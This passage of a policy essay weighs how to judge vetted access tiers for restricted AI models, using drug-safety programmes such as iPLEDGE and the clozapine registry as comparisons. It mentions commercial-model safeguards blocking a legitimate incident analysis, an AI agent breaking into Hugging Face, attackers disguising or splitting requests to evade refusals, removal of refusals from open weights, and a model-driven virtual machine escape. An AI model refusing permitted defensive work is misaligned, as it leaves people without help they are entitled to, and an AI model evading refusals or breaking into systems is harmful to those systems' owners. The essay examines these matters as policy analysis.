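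Comparing two sets of rules takes far more data. Suppose a stricter check halves misuse from two cases per 1,000 accounts to one. A developer would need about 23,500 accounts under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI's programme was probably too small for a comparison of incidents alone to be conclusive, even after the expansion it announced in April.

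### Isotretinoin

The makers of isotretinoin, the acne drug that causes birth defects, had many more users to study and a harm easier to recognise than misuse of an AI model. Their SMART programme, which began in 2002, was the first to tie supply of the drug to a negative pregnancy test. The shared iPLEDGE registry replaced it in 2006.

The *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the manufacturers' group IPMG, sets out the procedure. A patient who could become pregnant takes a pregnancy test and agrees to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. The patient then waits 30 days and takes a second test. After the doctor enters the result and the patient answers questions about the risks, the pharmacy can supply up to 30 days of the drug. The patient must collect it within seven days of the test and needs another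 test for each new supply.

The best direct comparison with SMART is a small study, *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (2011). Shin, Cheetham and colleagues studied 8,344 women at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, and checked medical charts to confirm pregnancies. Over four years, the women had 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 fetal exposures. The exposure rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE.

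That is a fall of 14%, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (P = 0.69). After statistical adjustment, the estimated risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the risk under SMART, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.61. The data are therefore consistent with iPLEDGE cutting the risk by almost two-thirds or raising it by more than half. A study would need roughly 230,000 courses under each programme to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 14% fall. A later review, *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, wrongly describes the fall at Kaiser as significant.

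National reports cover more pregnancies but are harder to interpret. MDedge's *iPledge* describes a study that found 6,740 pregnancies reported to the FDA among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017. Almost 70% of the reports came after iPLEDGE began. The programme probably increased reporting because its registry reports every known pregnancy to the manufacturer, so the 70% figure doesn't show that the programme failed.

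The yearly number of reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and was between 218 and 310 from 2011 to 2017, but this drop doesn't show that the programme worked either. Teenage pregnancies were falling nationally and more women were using long-acting contraception, as The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* points out. Doctors and patients may also have tired of filing reports.

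The researchers could turn the reports into rates for only four years, using figures released at a 2011 meeting, because they didn't know how many women took the drug in the other years. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tough restrictions have not stopped Accutane pregnancies*, 0.65% of female users became pregnant in 2006 and 0.33% in 2009, compared with 0.29% in a study of SMART. The studies counted pregnancies differently, so this comparison is weak too. When the newspaper asked the FDA about the results, the agency replied that registry information was confidential.

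### The manufacturers' defence of iPLEDGE

By the manufacturers' count, iPLEDGE detected at least 516 pregnancies over 16 years before the patient received any isotretinoin. These patients had all tested negative at first and positive after the 30-day wait. The second test protected those pregnancies from the drug, but the drug's label had required two negative tests since 2000, so SMART might have caught many of them too.

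IPMG also cites recent pregnancy rates of less than one per 1,000 patients. In Canada, where patients are supposed to have similar tests but no system enforces them, a study found about 25 pregnancies per 1,000 users during or soon after treatment. The Canadian researchers looked for pregnancies in a whole cohort from 1996 to 2011, while iPLEDGE depends on someone reporting them. But the Kaiser researchers also looked for pregnancies, by checking charts, and found only about three per 1,000 courses under both SMART and iPLEDGE. These figures could plausibly mean that enforced testing helps a lot and that iPLEDGE's additions to SMART helped little, although differences between the countries could also explain the lower US rates.

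Patients' knowledge explains very little about which of them became pregnant. In the programme's sixteenth year, over 96% of the patients who became pregnant passed the monthly comprehension test on their first try, as did over 95% of those who didn't. The surveys in the fentanyl programme had the same weakness.

iPLEDGE's burden is clearer than its benefit. In a study of 418 patients cited by the Philadelphia Inquirer, the programme's logistics led 30% of white patients and 44% of non-white patients to delay, interrupt or abandon treatment. Dermatology Times reports that prescriptions for both sexes fell from 100,000 a month to about 62,000 when the programme started. In insurance data covered in the utilisation review, prescriptions to women also fell, but their use of contraception barely changed in the long run.

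Some of the drop in reported pregnancies may therefore have occurred because fewer women got the drug. In one Colorado hospital system, 10.4% of female acne patients received isotretinoin, compared with 21.5% of male patients, according to *Prescribing Patterns of Oral Antibiotics and Isotretinoin for Acne*. The paperwork may explain only part of that gap, because women may seek help for milder acne and can use hormonal treatments that men can't.

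The FDA has since loosened the rules with changes approved in February 2026. Doctors can now accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun, and patients who miss their first collection date no longer have to wait 19 days, according to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The manufacturers had defended the wait, which had caught 12 pregnancies in about five years. The changes follow a 2023 instruction to stop recording the outcome of each pregnancy in the registry, which saves effort but will make the effect of the looser rules harder to judge. The FDA's advisers had asked for more data, according to Citeline's *iPLEDGE REMS*.

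### Why the FDA ended the clozapine programme

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs don't control. It can cause severe neutropenia, a serious shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. From 1989, American patients could get it only through programmes that required blood tests. In 2015, a single Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) replaced these programmes. Patients needed a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and then every month. The FDA (2025) removed the REMS on 13 June 2025 but still tells doctors to do the tests.

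FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) concluded that clozapine's risk was unchanged and that blood tests save lives. Of the 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before monitoring was widespread, 40 were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly monitoring, 18 of 585 severe cases had been fatal.

The agency couldn't tell whether doctors did the tests because of the programme. It had never fully enforced the programme, because technical failures in 2015 and 2021 threatened to cut patients off from the drug. Doctors who submitted the programme's forms eventually reported more than 90% compliance with the testing schedule. Insurance claims, which also covered doctors outside the programme, showed that new patients had a median of 2.1 or 3.1 tests a month, depending on the study, instead of about four.

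Deaths were rare despite the missed tests. Researchers working with the Department of Veterans Affairs followed 6,488 patients who were new to clozapine. About four in 1,000 developed severe neutropenia within a year, most often in the first three months (FDA, 2024). About 70% of the patients who stayed on the drug for six months appeared to have weekly tests most of the time. These veterans may have had better monitoring than other patients.

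The FDA also found that psychiatrists now learn about the risk in training and from treatment guidelines, which was not the case in 1989. In November 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting and verifying test results through the REMS was unnecessary for safe use, and by the same margin that the REMS training was unnecessary. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records that the dissenter in the first vote saw a role for the requirements in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

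Access was the other reason. About 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, out of an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million with treatment-resistant schizophrenia. In a survey of 196 physicians who had prescribed it, almost 60% agreed that the programme's requirements had delayed treatment, but about two-thirds thought the benefits of the blood-test requirements outweighed the drawbacks. The drug's other side effects and a shortage of psychiatric care also limit its use.

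The FDA's briefing for the advisers said that over 45,000 patients a year could have had treatment withheld or delayed under full enforcement. The FDA (2024) later replaced this figure with a count of 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. That count measures how often the programme set aside its own conditions, but doesn't show how many patients would have gone without the drug.

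### The harm from interrupted treatment

In a letter about the 2021 changeover, the American Psychiatric Association (2022) described a stable patient who lost access to clozapine because their psychiatrist couldn't enrol in the new system. The patient went into hospital, restarted the drug and had a cardiac arrest soon after the first dose. *New Clozapine REMS Update* reports that 70 of 106 respondents to a National Alliance on Mental Illness survey had experienced or heard of trouble filling a prescription since the changeover. People with a problem to report were probably more likely to answer.

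Larger studies confirm that stopping clozapine is dangerous, though they don't separate interruptions caused by paperwork from those with other causes. *In the aftermath of clozapine discontinuation* followed 2,250 Finnish patients who stopped after at least a year. Patients who restarted clozapine had about half the risk of returning to a psychiatric ward as those who took no antipsychotic. Their risk of death was less than a fifth as high, but healthier patients may have been more likely to restart. Patients who took another drug, olanzapine, also did well, so part of the danger comes from going untreated.

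*Clozapine and mortality*, a Danish study, found that extra deaths, including suicides, came after patients stopped the drug. Earlier Danish researchers had suspected that many patients stopped because they were already seriously ill. That could explain some of the deaths, but it is less convincing for the suicides.

### Lessons for an AI tier

A developer could end an approval process but keep the safeguards that provide most of the protection, as the FDA did when it ended the clozapine registry and kept the blood tests. If vetting for a defensive tier stopped being worthwhile, the developer could open the tier to everyone but still ban ransomware, monitor accounts and require strong logins.

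A rule is best judged by comparing the tier with the same tier without that rule. A developer that compares its vetted tier to an imaginary one without any checks will credit each form and certificate with the whole programme's safety. The isotretinoin manufacturers made a similar mistake when they compared their patients' pregnancy rate with the rate of unintended pregnancies among American women in general, though they admitted the groups weren't directly comparable.

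AI developers can run a fairer test when a defensive tier has a queue of applicants who have already passed the checks. The developer could admit them in random order and compare what the early and late groups fix over the next month. Some applicants have to wait anyway, so the test does little harm, provided that teams dealing with a live attack can skip the queue. It would measure benefits well, but misuse is too rare to measure this way, so the developer would have to rely on planted cases and audits for that.

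The clozapine case also gives developers a reason to record the harm from delays and suspensions, such as an intrusion that spread while a team waited for access. If staff often grant exceptions to keep customers working, the developer should find out whether the rule is needed before enforcing it more strictly.

The FDA could end its clozapine registry because doctors had learnt to monitor the drug and wanted to keep their patients safe, so most of them would keep testing without the registry. That reason doesn't fully apply to AI access, because malicious customers don't become safer with experience, though honest ones may learn good security habits. The usual reason to stop vetting will be that people can get the same help elsewhere, so refusing them access no longer prevents much harm.

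### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. By early December it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training to make it worse at hacking. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failures but leaving it far above its predecessor's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, so the reduction may not last.

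A developer deciding whether to keep a tier closed should compare its restricted model with the best open model on the same tasks, with the same tools and computing budget, because a general index is less exact. Suppose the restricted model succeeds at 60% of realistic attacks and the open one at 20%. Keeping an attacker out of the tier then lowers their success rate by 40 percentage points. If a new open model reaches 50%, the difference shrinks to 10 points. Vetting then prevents a quarter as much harm per malicious applicant but costs the same.

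### Whether attackers need the tier at all

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that restricting a model binds law-abiding companies while attackers use something else. Provos, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for regulating frontier models, tested the claim with software that guides a model through a long search for flaws. The software reproduced findings like those of Mythos using Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. With GLM 5.2, it produced a complete escape from a virtual machine through a simulated device in the program QEMU. GLM 5.2's maker charges $4.40 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 costs $50.

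This is good evidence that a skilled person can do serious offensive work with an open model. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because an expert built the software that organised the work. QEMU's developers also made the device for teaching, so the escape doesn't show that the model could break out of a typical commercial system. And reproducing a known kind of finding is easier than discovering it first.

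The objection is less convincing for ordinary hosted models. In OpenAI's internal test, trained refusals blocked nearly all of the most sensitive security requests. Attackers use ordinary accounts, often with stolen keys, but they have to disguise their requests or split them into smaller ones, and the developer may notice. An open model on the attacker's own computer never refuses once someone has trained the refusals out, and its maker can't see what the attacker does with it.

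That privacy affects how a developer should interpret its own incident figures. If careful criminals prefer open models, a vetted tier may have no incidents because they never applied, and it would look safe while preventing little. One attempt to break into the tier suggests that somebody thought the restricted model was worth the effort, as the group that reached Mythos Preview apparently did.

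Safeguards can also push defenders towards open models. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events. Provos reports that GLM 5.2, an open model, completed the analysis in hours on the company's own machines. Losing such work to open models is a drawback of the restrictions, and a vetted tier would reduce it by approving these teams before an emergency.

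The objection has less support in biology. Provos asked GLM 5.1 to design yeast that makes caffeine, a harmless task. The model identified real obstacles, but it set a target more than 100,000 times higher than any published yield and mixed established methods with invented parts. A bad laboratory design can waste weeks, whereas a programmer can test a bad exploit in seconds. In the trial of novices with mid-2025 models, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

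These results suggest that an open model's advice is a poor substitute for a vetted scientist's tools, at least where the user can't recognise the errors. If so, the biology tier protects a larger difference in capability than the cybersecurity tiers do, and should stay closed to unvetted users for longer. The results don't establish how much a current restricted model would help a trained biologist.

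### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The argument for admitting more people depends on how much good they do with the model. Project Glasswing has been far better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had a recorded fix.

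The percentage will understate the benefit if maintainers repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and many recent reports may need more time. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so a developer that counted repairs instead of discoveries would consider the project much less successful and spend more of its money on maintainers.

After a patch is published, the organisations that run the software still have to install it. Provos cites Verizon figures showing that companies fully resolved only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack in 2025, and took a median of 43 days to resolve one. To measure the benefit fairly, a developer should follow a sample of serious flaws from discovery to patch to installation, and record where each one was delayed.

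The developer should also subtract what its public model could have done. Suppose vetted users fix 50 serious flaws in a month. The developer gives its public model the unrepaired code and the same budget, and the model finds 35 of them. Restricted access then accounts for at most 15 of the discoveries. The public model may still have been worse at writing the repairs, so the developer should compare the repairs separately.

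### When to loosen, tighten or close a tier

A developer should write down its conditions before it sees the results, because it will be under pressure to read ambiguous figures in its own favor. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Drop or relax one requirement | Second reviews show that it mainly stops legitimate applicants, other checks catch nearly all the sham firms it stops, and monitoring detects at least 80% of planted misuse |
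| Add or strengthen a requirement | A confirmed serious case got through a gap that the new rule would close, monitoring falls below 80%, or a new model is much more capable than any open one |
| End vetting and open the tier to everyone | The best open model succeeds at nearly all the harmful tasks that the restricted model can do, at a similar cost, in two successive tests |
| Withdraw the tier | Serious misuse continues after the developer has tightened the rules, or the tier adds too little useful work to justify its risk |

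A developer can test a looser rule on part of the tier first. For instance, it could drop the one-year registration requirement for a random half of small testing firms and audit both halves closely for three months. It would quickly learn whether more good firms got in, but it probably wouldn't see enough misuse to measure a difference in safety, so it should also send sham firms through both versions of the check.

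After an incident, the developer should work out which step failed and change that step, rather than automatically making the rules stricter. If a thief stole a login from a well-run company, asking new applicants for another certificate wouldn't prevent the next theft. After a serious failure in a biological tier, the developer should suspend access while it investigates, because another failure could do irreversible harm.

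Opening a tier to everyone is hard to undo, because customers build products on it and attackers keep what they have learnt. The developer should open it in stages, starting with defensive work and leaving exploit development and attacks on critical infrastructure until last. It has reason to repeat the comparison after every major release of its own or of a competitor's open model. Even without a release, a review every six months would catch rules that no longer serve a purpose.
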